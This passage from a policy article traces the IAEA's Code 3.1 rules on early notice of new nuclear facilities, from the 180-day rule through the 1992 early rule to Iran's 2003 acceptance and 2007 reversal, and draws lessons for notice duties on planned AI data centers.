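# Early notice of new nuclear facilities: modified Code 3.1, Iran's dispute with the IAEA, and lessons for AI data centers

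## What is design information, and when did states have to provide it before 1992?

Code 3.1 sets how early a state must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, about a new nuclear facility. Until 1992 the deadline was about six months before nuclear material arrived at the plant. In February 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme, the IAEA's governing board asked states to report a plant when they decide to build it. Iran accepted the earlier deadline in 2003, announced in 2007 that it was returning to the older one, and has disputed its duty on and off since. Anyone who drafts a duty to give notice of planned AI data centers will also have to decide when in a project the notice falls due and who can change that date afterwards.

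### The treaty and the rules beneath it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) undertake to negotiate on disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons and keep a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology. Because an enrichment plant can produce material for either reactors or weapons, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. This duty covers all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it.

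The IAEA's staff, called the Secretariat and led by a Director General, carries out inspections and writes reports. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, makes policy and usually meets five times a year. The Board also decides whether a state is in non-compliance, meaning that it has not kept its safeguards agreement. Such a finding can lead to a report to the UN Security Council.

The NPT contains almost nothing about how inspections work. Those rules are in the safeguards agreement, a treaty between one state and the IAEA. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a committee open to all IAEA members drafted a model text between June 1970 and March 1971, and the Board approved it by consensus that April. Every agreement under the NPT with a non-nuclear-weapon state follows this model. Iran's agreement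 entered into force on 15 May 1974. The IAEA published it that year as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*. Specialists usually call it INFCIRC/214, its document number.

Even this agreement mostly lays down principles. The working details are in the subsidiary arrangements, a much more complex text. National parliaments do not need to ratify it, as the nonproliferation analyst James Acton explained in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (2009). Under Article 39 of Iran's agreement, the two sides can change the subsidiary arrangements by mutual consent, without amending the agreement itself. In practice, they do this by exchanging letters. Iran and the IAEA later disagreed over whether Iran could undo such an exchange on its own.

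The Secretariat starts from a blank form, the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (1974). A general part covers the whole country, and a separate attachment covers each facility. Heading 3 of the general part's ten numbered headings covers the information that the state provides, and item 3.1 under it covers information on facilities, hence the name "Code 3.1".

An Additional Protocol is a separate agreement, based on a model that the Board approved in 1997, that gives the IAEA more information and wider access than a safeguards agreement alone. Code 3.1 is not part of the Additional Protocol, though people sometimes confuse the two, and a state that has never signed one can still owe the IAEA early notice of a new plant. A small quantities protocol suspends most safeguards duties for a state that has very little nuclear material.

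### What the state has to describe

Design information is what a state tells the IAEA about a facility's purpose, location, capacity, layout and flow of nuclear material. A gas centrifuge plant is a useful example because much of the dispute over Iran has been about such plants.

Such a plant feeds uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed, into fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in cascades, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. The same machines can make uranium with a few percent of uranium-235, which fuels power reactors, and uranium with around 90 percent, which is weapons material.

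Under Article 43 of its agreement, Iran would give a plant's general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location. Inspectors can learn a good deal from capacity alone. Of the two plants that Iran declared at Natanz in February 2003, the pilot plant was to hold about 1,000 centrifuges and the commercial one more than 50,000, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran would also describe the plant's general arrangement. For a centrifuge plant, that means the station where workers connect and heat the cylinders of feed gas, the cascade hall, the points where enriched and depleted gas come off, and the route that the material takes between them. The description would also cover features relevant to accounting and monitoring, and the operator's procedures for measuring flows and taking inventory.

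Article 8 limits the IAEA to requesting the minimum information it needs, and if Iran considers a drawing particularly sensitive, inspectors can study it in Iran without taking it away. The duty to provide design information applies only to nuclear facilities. Under the agreement, these do not include workshops that make centrifuge parts or plants that produce heavy water, which some reactors need. The IAEA acknowledged both exclusions in 2003, while it was asking Iran about such sites. A state can therefore make thousands of centrifuges without having to give the IAEA any design information, as long as it has no facility to put them in.

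### What inspectors do with it

Safeguards rest on bookkeeping. The IAEA divides a plant into zones, which it calls material balance areas, and for each one it works out over a set period:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing physical inventory

Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 20 and ships 15. The books should show 105. If a physical count finds 104.9, then 0.1 tonnes is unaccounted for. The cause might be theft, residue in the pipes or a badly calibrated scale, which is why Article 30 requires the IAEA to give the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

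The sum depends on accurate measurements, and the IAEA needs the design information to decide where to take them. Under Article 46 it uses the information to draw the boundaries of the zones and choose key measurement points. In a centrifuge plant the natural points are where full cylinders go in and come out, since cylinders can be weighed but gas in a running cascade can't. The state may also ask for a special zone around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what crosses the boundary without needing to study everything inside it.

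Inspectors use cameras and seals to cover what weighing the material misses. The IAEA (2007) reported that in January 2007 Iran connected a container with about 8.7 tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride to the feed autoclave of the larger Natanz plant. The autoclave, the heated vessel from which the gas enters the cascades, was under IAEA seal, and the IAEA was asking to move cameras into the cascade hall. Such a seal is useful only if the gas has no other way in, and inspectors can't know this without knowing the pipework.

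The choice of points also has a legal effect, because Article 76 limits inspectors' access in routine inspections to the "strategic points" specified in the subsidiary arrangements. The IAEA selects those points from the design information, so an incomplete description can narrow what inspectors have a right to see, at least until someone notices and reopens the matter.

Finally, inspectors look for ways an operator could take material out or misuse the plant. In a centrifuge plant, this could be an extra valve on a withdrawal line, or piping that would let staff reconnect the cascades to reach a higher enrichment. Such things are much easier to rule out while a plant is being built. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) made this argument to the Board about an unfinished reactor at Arak, saying that being kept out hurt the IAEA's ability to ensure that nobody built diversion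 pathways into the facility.

### The questionnaire and design verification

A state submits complete design information on an IAEA form called the design information questionnaire, which it can fill in only once the design is reasonably finished. On the day a government decides to build, it may know little more than the site, purpose and rough capacity, so the deadline for the completed questionnaire can't sensibly be that early.

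The IAEA then checks the state's description of the plant. Article 48 allows it to send inspectors to compare the plant with the description, a procedure known as design verification. Unlike an inspection of nuclear material, this does not require any material to be on the site. Inspectors went to Natanz three times between March and early June 2003 to verify the design and take environmental samples at the pilot plant, which had not yet started up. By 2007 the larger plant was running, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions* (2007) records a monthly visit there that combined an inspection with design verification.

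The IAEA's legal right to verify a facility's design continues after the facility starts operating and even after it closes, according to a Secretariat paper that the Board approved in 1992 and that Rosenthal and colleagues reprint in their history. But the IAEA rarely went back to verify a design a second time in the years before the paper, according to the same history.

### Six months, more or less

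Article 42 of Iran's agreement requires the state to provide design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility", and the subsidiary arrangements are to specify the time limits. Taken alone, the phrase could support almost any deadline, from the week the architects finish their first drawings to shortly before the first delivery of uranium.

The original Code 3.1 required the state to submit the completed questionnaire "normally not later than 180 days" before the facility was due to receive nuclear material for the first time. "Normally" left room for exceptions, though later paraphrases tend to drop it, including the IAEA's own in 2003. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the rule set no fixed reporting time, because the 180 days were counted back from an event that the state itself scheduled. A government that took six years to build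 a plant could wait five and a half years before submitting the questionnaire, and if it postponed the first delivery, the deadline moved as well.

It is harder than it should be to say when this rule began. Acton dates it to 1976, and so did Iran when it announced its return to the rule. But 1976 is when Iran's own copy took effect. The IAEA reported in 2003 that the general part of Iran's subsidiary arrangements had been in force from 1976 until 26 February 2003, with what was standard text for all states until 1992. (The two sides had been slow. Under Article 40 they were to make every effort to finish within ninety days of May 1974.)

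The blank form is older than that. Many of its pages are dated 12 March 1974, the first page is labelled "Fifth Revision", and the 1974 table of contents already lists information on facilities as item 3.1. But the IAEA replaced the page with the actual time limits in July 1992, so we can't tell from the form whether the 180-day limit was there in 1974.

In 2009 the Legal Adviser gave the Board a third figure, saying the old version had been accepted as meeting Article 42's requirements for "some 22 years" before the 1992 decision. That would date its acceptance to 1970, the year the NPT entered into force, which can't be exact because the Board didn't approve the model agreement behind Article 42 until April 1971.

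The 180-day rule can't be older than the model agreement of 1971, and it bound Iran from 1976. The Secretariat probably wrote it into its standard text between 1971 and 1974, though this is a guess. By 1992 the rule was at least sixteen years old and more likely about twenty, and the difference doesn't seem to matter to the later legal argument.

In the 1992 paper, the Secretariat told the Board that the 180-day rule had "come to mean" delivery at any time between 30 and 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. The drafters had intended 180 days as the shortest normal notice, but it had become the longest. The same paper credits a number of states with routinely sending information during planning and construction. But a state that gave 30 days' notice left the IAEA a month to choose measurement points, obtain and install equipment and find inspectors. By then, Rosenthal and colleagues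 add, construction was often too far along to check details that are visible only at earlier stages.

States that never meant to declare a plant were a bigger problem than cooperative states that filed late. Such a state could build the entire plant and still comply with its agreement until the deadline passed, 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. For example, the larger Natanz plant was already under construction when Iran first declared it to the IAEA in February 2003. The plant was meant to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges, but Iran said that no nuclear material was due there in the near future, so it did not yet owe the IAEA a questionnaire.

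## What did the IAEA Board change in 1992?

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider search rights in Iraq, and its teams found a nuclear weapons programme that ordinary inspections had missed for years. Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear material. But several of its largest plants were still under construction, and Code 3.1 did not yet require Iraq to report them.

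### What Iraq could build without telling anyone

Iraq had declared three facilities at its Al Tuwaitha research centre: two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel. On routine visits, inspectors saw only agreed points inside these facilities. In other buildings on the site, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, Iraqi staff separated plutonium from uranium they had secretly irradiated, turned uranium oxide into metal and other compounds, and ran equipment for electromagnetic isotope separation. That method uses a magnet to bend a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 ions follow a tighter curve, so a collector can catch them separately. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also reported, in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), that Iraq ran part of its covert programme close to research that was under safeguards.

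The production plants were elsewhere in the country. By the time of the war, a uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira and an electromagnetic separation plant at Al Tarmiya were working with nuclear material, so Iraq had broken even the 180-day rule at both. A second electromagnetic plant at Ash Sharqat and a centrifuge plant at Al Furat were well advanced but had not received any nuclear material. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that Iraq was under "no firm obligation" to tell the IAEA about these two, or about a weapons plant at Al Atheer, until 180 days before bringing material in.

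If a foreign government had found the Ash Sharqat site before the war and told the IAEA, Iraq could have answered that it planned to declare the plant when the time came, and nothing about the building would have proved otherwise. The IAEA might not have been able to act on the tip anyway. At least one member state already suspected Al Tarmiya, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a lead without much stronger evidence. It could enter an undeclared site only through a special inspection, a visit beyond the places that routine inspections cover, which people had come to see as confrontational.

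Earlier notice of construction would have dealt with only part of the problem. Iraq also produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate that was too impure to fall under the agreement's ordinary reporting rules, and it bought centrifuge parts abroad from suppliers whose governments had no duty to report the sales. The IAEA took up those gaps separately. A government that hid plants it already had a duty to declare would presumably have ignored an earlier deadline as well. But under an early deadline, an unreported building site is already a breach when someone finds it, even if the government says it intended to declare the site later.

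### The Secretariat's proposal

Pressure to act built up quickly. In September 1991 the Board found Iraq in non-compliance for a second time, as the IAEA told the Security Council. The same month, the twelve members of the European Community submitted proposals for stronger safeguards to the IAEA's General Conference. The Board was still working through them in February 1992, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the UK Parliament. On 23 October 1991, IAEA Director General Hans Blix addressed the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee in his *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq* (1991). Rosenthal and colleagues quote him as saying that the inspection system "should be given sharper teeth".

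In November 1991 the Secretariat sent the Board its first proposal, GOV/2554, with one attachment on special inspections and one on design information. It chose these subjects because it thought the IAEA already had the authority it needed. That is probably why the Board approved both so quickly, within about three months. The wider rights of access that the IAEA wanted had to wait for the Additional Protocol in 1997.

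The two attachments, on special inspections and design information, serve the same purpose. The IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) gives the main purpose of strengthening safeguards as detecting and getting access to undeclared activities "that should have been declared". In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could carry out special inspections at undeclared locations, though it expected these to be rare. The change to design information affected what a state should have declared. Moving the deadline from the end of a project to its beginning meant that a state should also declare a facility during the years it was under construction.

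Under the November draft, states would amend their subsidiary arrangements and send the IAEA a first outline of the design once they had decided to build, authorize or modify a plant. They would send more detail during construction and testing. The Secretariat wanted to make it less likely that a state could bring a plant to the point of operation without the IAEA knowing, to remove any doubt about whether the state meant to place the plant under safeguards, and to help the IAEA work out how to safeguard it.

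The first two aims were a response to Iraq. The last has more to do with cooperative states, and most of the argument in the paper's final version is about it. The Secretariat wrote that if the IAEA knew about a plant early, designers could include features that make safeguards easier, and the IAEA would have time to budget for and carry out any research it needed. The state, the operator and the IAEA could also agree on when to install equipment and check the design. The Secretariat said changes were best made in the preliminary design phase, when they would cause the least trouble. It promised that any changes it proposed would be consistent with prudent management of the plant and would not hamper or delay construction.

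### The objections

Four of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia) endorsed the proposal, and China did not comment. Endorsing it put little burden on those four because the change applied only to states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which the NPT requires of non-nuclear-weapon states.

States that would have to report were more worried. Germany said it would be hard to determine what information was relevant at the earliest stage of a project, and Canada, Egypt and Cuba agreed. This is a fair objection to requiring a full questionnaire, since a government that has just decided to build may not have chosen a contractor, let alone a layout. The final text mostly meets the objection by requiring very little at first. A state has to identify the facility and give basic facts such as its purpose, capacity and location,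 but it has to describe the equipment and the flow of material only if those details are available.

India and Zaire argued that information from the earliest stage was too trivial and too expensive to collect. A page of basic facts shouldn't cost much, so the two complaints make more sense as an objection to the later stages, when a state would have to keep sending updates on a changing design. Mexico, Indonesia, the Philippines and Cuba also raised the issue of cost. During a related debate at the same session, on reports of nuclear exports, Blix asked governments what they would pay for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small.

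Bulgaria had a more specific worry, that a state might need a foreign designer's consent before it could send the IAEA anything, since foreign firms often helped to design nuclear plants. The approved text doesn't really answer this. It applies the same rules to imported facilities, with no exception for drawings that belong to somebody else. A state in that position would have to settle the matter in its contract with the supplier before it decided to build.

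Some of the resistance had little to do with design information. India and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT and accepted safeguards only on particular facilities, said the existing measures were adequate but poorly implemented in states with comprehensive agreements. Cuba pointed out that safeguards agreements were voluntary. Belgium wanted the new measures to apply to everyone. Rosenthal and colleagues describe this as a frequent demand among non-nuclear-weapon states, which would be taking on duties that their nuclear-armed neighbours on the Board didn't share.

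Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, proposed a compromise in which states would provide design information in stages, including a preliminary questionnaire before construction. The approved text has this structure, but it's unclear how much the two countries influenced it. Rosenthal and colleagues imply that the Secretariat heard these objections and then revised its paper in January 1992. But they cite GOV/OR.777 for both the objections and the Brazilian proposal, and according to the IAEA, those are the minutes of the February session, not of the Board's first discussion in December 1991. So the speakers they quote were probably responding to the revised text, which already called for a questionnaire 180 days before construction. Brazil may have made the same suggestion in December, but the Secretariat had already proposed staging in its November draft.

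### The steps of the early rule

The IAEA issued the approved text on 1 April 1992 as GOV/2554/Attachment 2/Rev.2, and Rosenthal and colleagues reprint it in full. It sets out what became known as modified Code 3.1, or the early rule:

- As soon as a state decides to build a facility, to authorize its construction or to modify an existing one, it gives the IAEA preliminary design information.
- As the design develops, it provides more, early in each phase of the project: definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning.
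- At least 180 days before construction starts, it submits a completed design information questionnaire based on the preliminary construction plans.
- At least 180 days before the facility first receives nuclear material, it submits a completed questionnaire describing the plant as built.

The early rule therefore has two 180-day deadlines. Its last step is the old 180-day requirement in slightly stricter form, so the rule, often described as the replacement for the 180-day rule, replaces it only for the first notice. Where the original Code 3.1 used "normally", the 1992 text uses "in any event" for both questionnaires. The change was probably deliberate, since states had stretched "normally" to cover 30 days' notice.

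The steps also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Once nuclear material is inside a plant, inspectors can look for shipping records and traces of the material. The start of construction is visible from a satellite. A decision to build may exist only in a government's files, and the approved text doesn't define it. It could be a minister's signature, a budget line, a licence or a contract with a supplier. The text also covers the decision to "authorize" construction, which helps with plants that a private company builds under licence, since the licence has a date. When a government builds a plant for itself, it can largely choose which date to give for the decision, unless somebody obtains the documents. The text doesn't define the start of construction either, but that date can be disputed by months at most.

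### A worked timeline

A state might decide on 1 January 2030 to build an enrichment plant, start construction on 1 January 2031 and bring in the first nuclear material on 1 January 2035.

| Date | Event | Due under the 180-day rule | Due under the early rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | Decision to build | Nothing | Preliminary design information |
| During 2030 | Design work | Nothing | Further information as the design develops |
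| 5 July 2030 | 180 days before construction | Nothing | Questionnaire based on construction plans |
| 1 January 2031 | Construction starts | Nothing | Further information during construction and commissioning |
| 5 July 2034 | 180 days before first material | Completed questionnaire | Questionnaire on the plant as built |
| 1 January 2035 | First nuclear material arrives | | |

The state would first notify the IAEA on 5 July 2034 under the old rule and on 1 January 2030 under the new one, which is 1,646 days, or about four and a half years, earlier. If the state followed the looser practice that had developed by 1992 and gave 30 days' notice, the IAEA would first hear of the plant on 2 December 2034.

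The extra time covers all of construction. Under the early rule, inspectors could visit from 2031 and watch workers lay the pipes and install the feed and withdrawal stations. Under the old rule, they would first see this work in the second half of 2034, when it would be finished or nearly finished.

If the state puts off the first delivery of material until 1 January 2037, the old deadline moves to 5 July 2036. If it finishes the plant but never brings material in, the old deadline never comes. Under the early rule, neither choice changes the date of the first notice, because the state has already made the decision that triggers it. The state could still postpone the as-built questionnaire, but by then the IAEA would have known about the plant for years.

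The early rule also creates something close to a waiting period, which the drafters may not have intended. Suppose the state wanted to start construction on 1 March 2030, two months after deciding to build. The questionnaire would have been due on 2 September 2029, four months before the decision. The state would have to either file while the project was still under discussion or leave about six months between the decision and the start of construction. This is hardly a burden for a large nuclear plant, since design and licensing usually take longer, but it would matter more for something that a builder can start quickly.

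### A call to states

The Board asked for these steps but did not impose them. It approved a recommendation to "call upon" all parties to comprehensive safeguards agreements to provide the information, and to request that the Secretariat and those parties adapt their subsidiary arrangements "where appropriate".

The second part was necessary because the deadline is in the subsidiary arrangements, which the IAEA and a state can change only by agreement. In September 1992, the IAEA told its General Conference that adopting the recommendations "requires the amendment of the Subsidiary Arrangements", and that the Secretariat had begun consulting member states. Each government therefore had to accept the new text, and until it did, the old Code 3.1 remained in its arrangements. Iran did not accept until 2003, and in the meantime different countries used different versions of the rule.

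Later descriptions tend to blur this. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, wrote that the Board stressed in 1992 that early design information "was required", which is stronger than what the Board approved. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1994) lists early provision of design information among "measures already taken". That is accurate about the Board's decision, but it does not show how many states had changed their arrangements.

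The decision is more than a request, because the approved paper opens by recalling states' existing duty to provide information on a new facility "as early as possible". It then asks states to follow the new steps while the amendments are still pending. The Board also adopted Germany's proposed changes to the recommendation, including swapping the order of its two parts. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the changes were meant to reflect that the safeguards agreement takes precedence over the subsidiary arrangements. As a result, the call to provide information comes first and applies before the amendments are complete.

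The Secretariat's legal view also supported this. When it sorted its proposals for stronger safeguards in 1996, it listed early design information among the measures it could carry out under existing authority, citing the model agreement's articles on design information. It listed ten-year plans for a state's nuclear programme, which later became part of the Additional Protocol, among those that needed new legal authority.

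So the Secretariat believed that the safeguards agreement already gave it the right to ask for early information, but that each state's subsidiary arrangements had to change before the new deadlines took effect. These positions are compatible as long as states agree to the change and stick to it. The Board's text does not cover a state that agrees and later changes its mind, and it sets no date by which states had to agree.

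## Why did Iran accept the early rule in 2003 and drop it in 2007?

Iran kept the original Code 3.1 for eleven years after the Board called for earlier notice, and accepted the early rule only after outsiders had found two of its building sites. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large underground nuclear site at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. At the IAEA's General Conference that September, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei asked Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the vice president who ran Iran's atomic energy organisation, whether this was true. Aghazadeh described some of Iran's plans and agreed to an October visit, which did not take place until 21 and 22 February 2003.

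Over those two days Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz, confirmed that it was building the heavy water plant, and told ElBaradei that it would accept the early rule. It confirmed the acceptance in a letter dated 26 February.

### Had Iran broken the 180-day rule?

Iran argued that the 180-day rule had not yet required it to report the sites. Readers can test this claim against the dates in the IAEA's June 2003 report.

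| Site | First nuclear material | Questionnaire due under the 180-day rule | Iran told the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot enrichment plant, Natanz | June 2003, if the first tests used uranium | December 2002 | February 2003 |
| Larger enrichment plant, Natanz | 2005 at the earliest | July 2004 at the earliest | February 2003 |
| Heavy water plant, Arak | None | Never | February 2003 |
| Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, Tehran | 2000 at the latest | 2000 at the latest | February 2003 |

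Iran was right about the larger Natanz plant, which wasn't due to receive its first centrifuges until early 2005. It was also right about the heavy water plant, because that is not a nuclear facility under the safeguards agreement.

It is less clear whether Iran declared the pilot plant on time. Iran planned to start it in June 2003 with tests of single centrifuges. If it meant to feed uranium into those machines, the deadline for giving 180 days' notice fell in December 2002, or on 1 January 2003 at the latest, and Iran declared the plant seven to eleven weeks late. It would have met the deadline if ElBaradei's visit had gone ahead in October. But other states had long given only 30 days' notice without consequence, and by that standard the preliminary design information Iran sent on both plants in May was just about early enough. The IAEA left both Natanz plants out of its June 2003 list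 of Iran's failures.

The failures it did list mostly concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 and never reported: 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride and 400 kilograms each of two other compounds. The supplier country confirmed the sale only after repeated requests from the IAEA. Iran kept the material at an undeclared laboratory in Tehran, where staff turned most of one compound into uranium metal in 2000. Iran said it had not needed to report the import because the total was below one "effective kilogram", which is ten tonnes for natural uranium. The IAEA replied that this threshold only determines whether a state must also announce an import in advance. Iran had therefore missed even the old rule's deadline for declaring the laboratory, by several years.

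Iran's record elsewhere also makes it hard to believe that it was simply following the timetable at Natanz. In 2000 it declared a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan that was still years from producing anything. Iran was therefore willing to give early notice when it suited, and it decided not to for Natanz.

### What Iran got and gave in 2003

By 2003, Iran probably had little to lose from accepting the early rule. The plants it would most have wanted to keep secret were already public, and refusing the rule would have suggested that there were more. The IAEA was also asking awkward questions, such as how Iran could have designed a centrifuge plant without ever testing a machine with uranium, as Iran claimed. Iran may also have been influenced by the prospect of a US invasion of Iraq, which came about three weeks after the letter and which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes.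 These are inferences from the timing. Iran said only that it was agreeing to what the Board had asked for in 1992.

The early rule did give the IAEA new information. On 5 May 2003 Iran told the agency for the first time that it intended to build a heavy water research reactor at Arak, the IR-40, with construction due to start in 2004. It also reported a plan to build a fuel manufacturing plant at Isfahan. Iran later said that it would finish the reactor by 2009. If the first fuel had arrived at the start of that year, the old rule would not have required Iran to report the reactor until July 2008, about five years later than it did.

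Iran did not always follow the rule, however. In about 2004, it was late in telling the IAEA that it was digging tunnels at Isfahan for parts of its enrichment programme, according to Ynetnews' *Iran blames nuclear secrecy on US, Israel*, a report based on letters that the Associated Press obtained.

### From sanctions to suspension

In early 2006 the IAEA Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and in February Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2008). Iran had been applying the protocol provisionally, without ratifying it. An Additional Protocol requires a state to report its long-term nuclear plans and its centrifuge manufacturing, so once Iran dropped it, only the early rule still set a specific deadline for Iran to report a new plant before or during construction.

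Security Council resolution 1737, adopted on 23 December 2006 and reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iran's Nuclear Programme in a Dangerous Poker Game* (2007), ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and all work on heavy water projects, including the Arak reactor, and asked the IAEA to verify the suspension. Iran did not comply, and on 24 March 2007 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1747. It added no new demands, according to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Broadens Iran Sanctions* (2007), but it banned Iranian arms exports and put 28 more officials and organisations under travel and financial restrictions.

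Iran responded the next day, when government spokesman Gholam-Hossein Elham said it would stop applying the changes it had accepted in 2003. The cabinet told the atomic energy organisation to carry out the decision, but on 28 March the IAEA said it had still received nothing official. In a formal letter dated 29 March, Iran said it had "suspended" the early rule and would "revert" to the 1976 version of Code 3.1.

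The IAEA replied on 30 March, calling the decision regrettable and asking Iran to reconsider. It circulated both letters to the Board as GOV/INF/2007/8. The main legal dispute became whether Iran could return to the old rule without the IAEA's consent, but from then on Iran acted as though it could.

### The reasons Iran gave

Iran publicly gave the sanctions as its reason. Elham said the decision was a response to an "illegal and bullying" resolution. Iran Watch's *IAEO* (2007), an Iranian news report from 28 March, also includes the government's complaint that the Council had tried to deprive Iran of its rights under the NPT. The NPT sets no deadline for telling the IAEA, but the report describes it as requiring six months' notice, which would make the early rule look optional.

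In the letter to the IAEA, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, instead emphasized threats of attack by the United States and Israel. He wrote that Iran had to protect information that would help them attack, and would do so "so long as such threats of military action persist". He also accused the IAEA of repeatedly failing to keep sensitive information confidential. Finally, Iran pointed out that its parliament had never ratified the 2003 change.

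Soltanieh's complaint about leaks had some basis, because the Associated Press had both letters by 30 March, the day the IAEA sent its reply. But a letter that goes to 35 governments is much easier to leak than an engineering drawing, and Iran already had the right to keep its most sensitive drawings in Iran.

The threat of attack is harder to dismiss. The journalist Gareth Porter, writing for Common Dreams (2009), argues that it was the real cause of Iran's decision to drop the rule. He cites press reports from December 2006 that a second US aircraft carrier group was heading for the Persian Gulf, and a February 2007 report that an aide to Vice President Dick Cheney had called an attack that year a real possibility. On 3 April, Hamidreza Taraghi, a politician from a party allied to the government, said that Iran should not volunteer information about its sites because the Americans might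 misuse it.

Elham announced the decision on 25 March, so it can't have been prompted by the large US naval exercise that Porter also emphasizes, which began on 27 March, two days before the letter. The announcement came one day after the resolution, which is strong evidence that the resolution at least set the date. Iran had also responded to its referral to the Security Council in 2006 by reducing cooperation, and in April 2007 Aghazadeh suggested that another resolution might lead to further cuts (Kerr 2007, *Iran Advances Nuclear Program, Defies UN*).

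Both explanations could be true, with the sanctions deciding when Iran retaliated and the fear of attack helping to decide what it withheld. Iran still cooperated at the larger Natanz plant, whose location was already known. On 22 March, two days before the resolution, it had agreed to unannounced inspections there, and the IAEA carried out four by the end of August. Iran stopped giving early notice of sites that nobody knew about yet, where secrecy would protect it from bombing.

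The security argument is a problem for a notice rule because a state that fears an attack has a real reason to hide a new plant, and a state that wants a secret weapons programme can give the same reason. David Albright, a former UN inspector, said at the time that Iran might be planning a backup enrichment plant that would survive an attack. Iran disclosed such a plant, Fordow, in September 2009. The fear of attack had some basis, since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, though by then the locations of Natanz and Fordow were known without the IAEA's files.

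### The refusal at Arak

The first practical effect was at Arak, a site that Iran had already declared. The IR-40 reactor there was to be a 40-megawatt research reactor running on natural uranium, with heavy water to slow the neutrons and carry away heat. Iran said it was for research, training and making medical and industrial isotopes. Such reactors also produce plutonium, which can be used in weapons once it is separated from the spent fuel. Separation requires hot cells, which are heavily shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. Iran was building hot cells at Arak.

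Inspectors had last verified the design on 29 January 2007, according to the IAEA (2007). On 13 April Iran wrote that it would not accept another visit. It argued that under the old rule it did not yet owe the IAEA any design information on the reactor, because construction was at an early stage and nuclear material would not arrive for a long time. It therefore considered a visit to check the design unjustified, particularly as inspectors had already been there.

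Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, replied on 18 April. According to Kerr, he argued that Iran could not change the subsidiary arrangements by itself. He also argued that Code 3.1 governs when a state provides design information, not when the IAEA may check it. The right to check comes from Article 48 of the safeguards agreement, so even if Iran could go back to an older Code 3.1 by itself, the IAEA would keep that right. Iran wrote again on 25 April and 14 May but did not change its position.

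The IAEA repeated the point in its report of 23 May 2007, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007), and added that the stage of construction made no difference. Iran had already sent information on the IR-40 in 2003 under the early rule, and a later change in the deadline could not undo that. Its answer would have made more sense for a reactor that it had never declared.

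Refusing the visits was also a more serious breach than withholding information. In 2009 the IAEA's Legal Adviser told the Board that withholding information required by the early rule was inconsistent with Iran's subsidiary arrangements, while refusing the visits was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself.

Iran had grounds to suspect that the visits had more than one purpose. The Legal Adviser acknowledged that the IAEA normally sets their frequency according to safeguards needs, and added that visits to the IR-40 reactor at Arak also let it report on whether Iran was obeying the Security Council's order to stop building the reactor. Iran rejected that order, so in its view an inspector at Arak was also collecting evidence for the next round of sanctions. This second purpose doesn't weaken the IAEA's legal right to visit, but it probably explains why Iran resisted at Arak and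 not at Natanz.

During the refusal, the IAEA had to monitor the reactor by satellite. The images showed that construction was continuing, but they couldn't show the inside of buildings, so the IAEA could not properly monitor work on the hot cells.

On 12 July 2007 Iran agreed to let inspectors return, and they verified the design on 30 July, three and a half months after the refusal. Iran Watch's *IAEA Inspectors Visit Heavy Water Facilities in Arak* (2007), another Iranian news report, says that the visit lasted about five hours and that suspending Code 3.1 had "deprived" inspectors of access to Arak, a connection the IAEA denied.

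Iran restored inspectors' access but did not return to the early rule. In August 2007, Iran and the IAEA finished a work plan for settling their disputes. The plan records the Arak visit, new inspectors and longer visas, but doesn't mention Code 3.1. That month the IAEA reported no progress on the rule, and IAEA (2008) reported the same the following May.

The settlement at Arak did not last either. By March 2009 Iran was refusing visits again and, according to the Legal Adviser, gave its April 2007 letter as the reason. Inspectors regained access that August. Iran had also stopped sending updated design information on the reactor, so even when inspectors could visit, they were comparing a changing building with an old description.

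### Darkhovin

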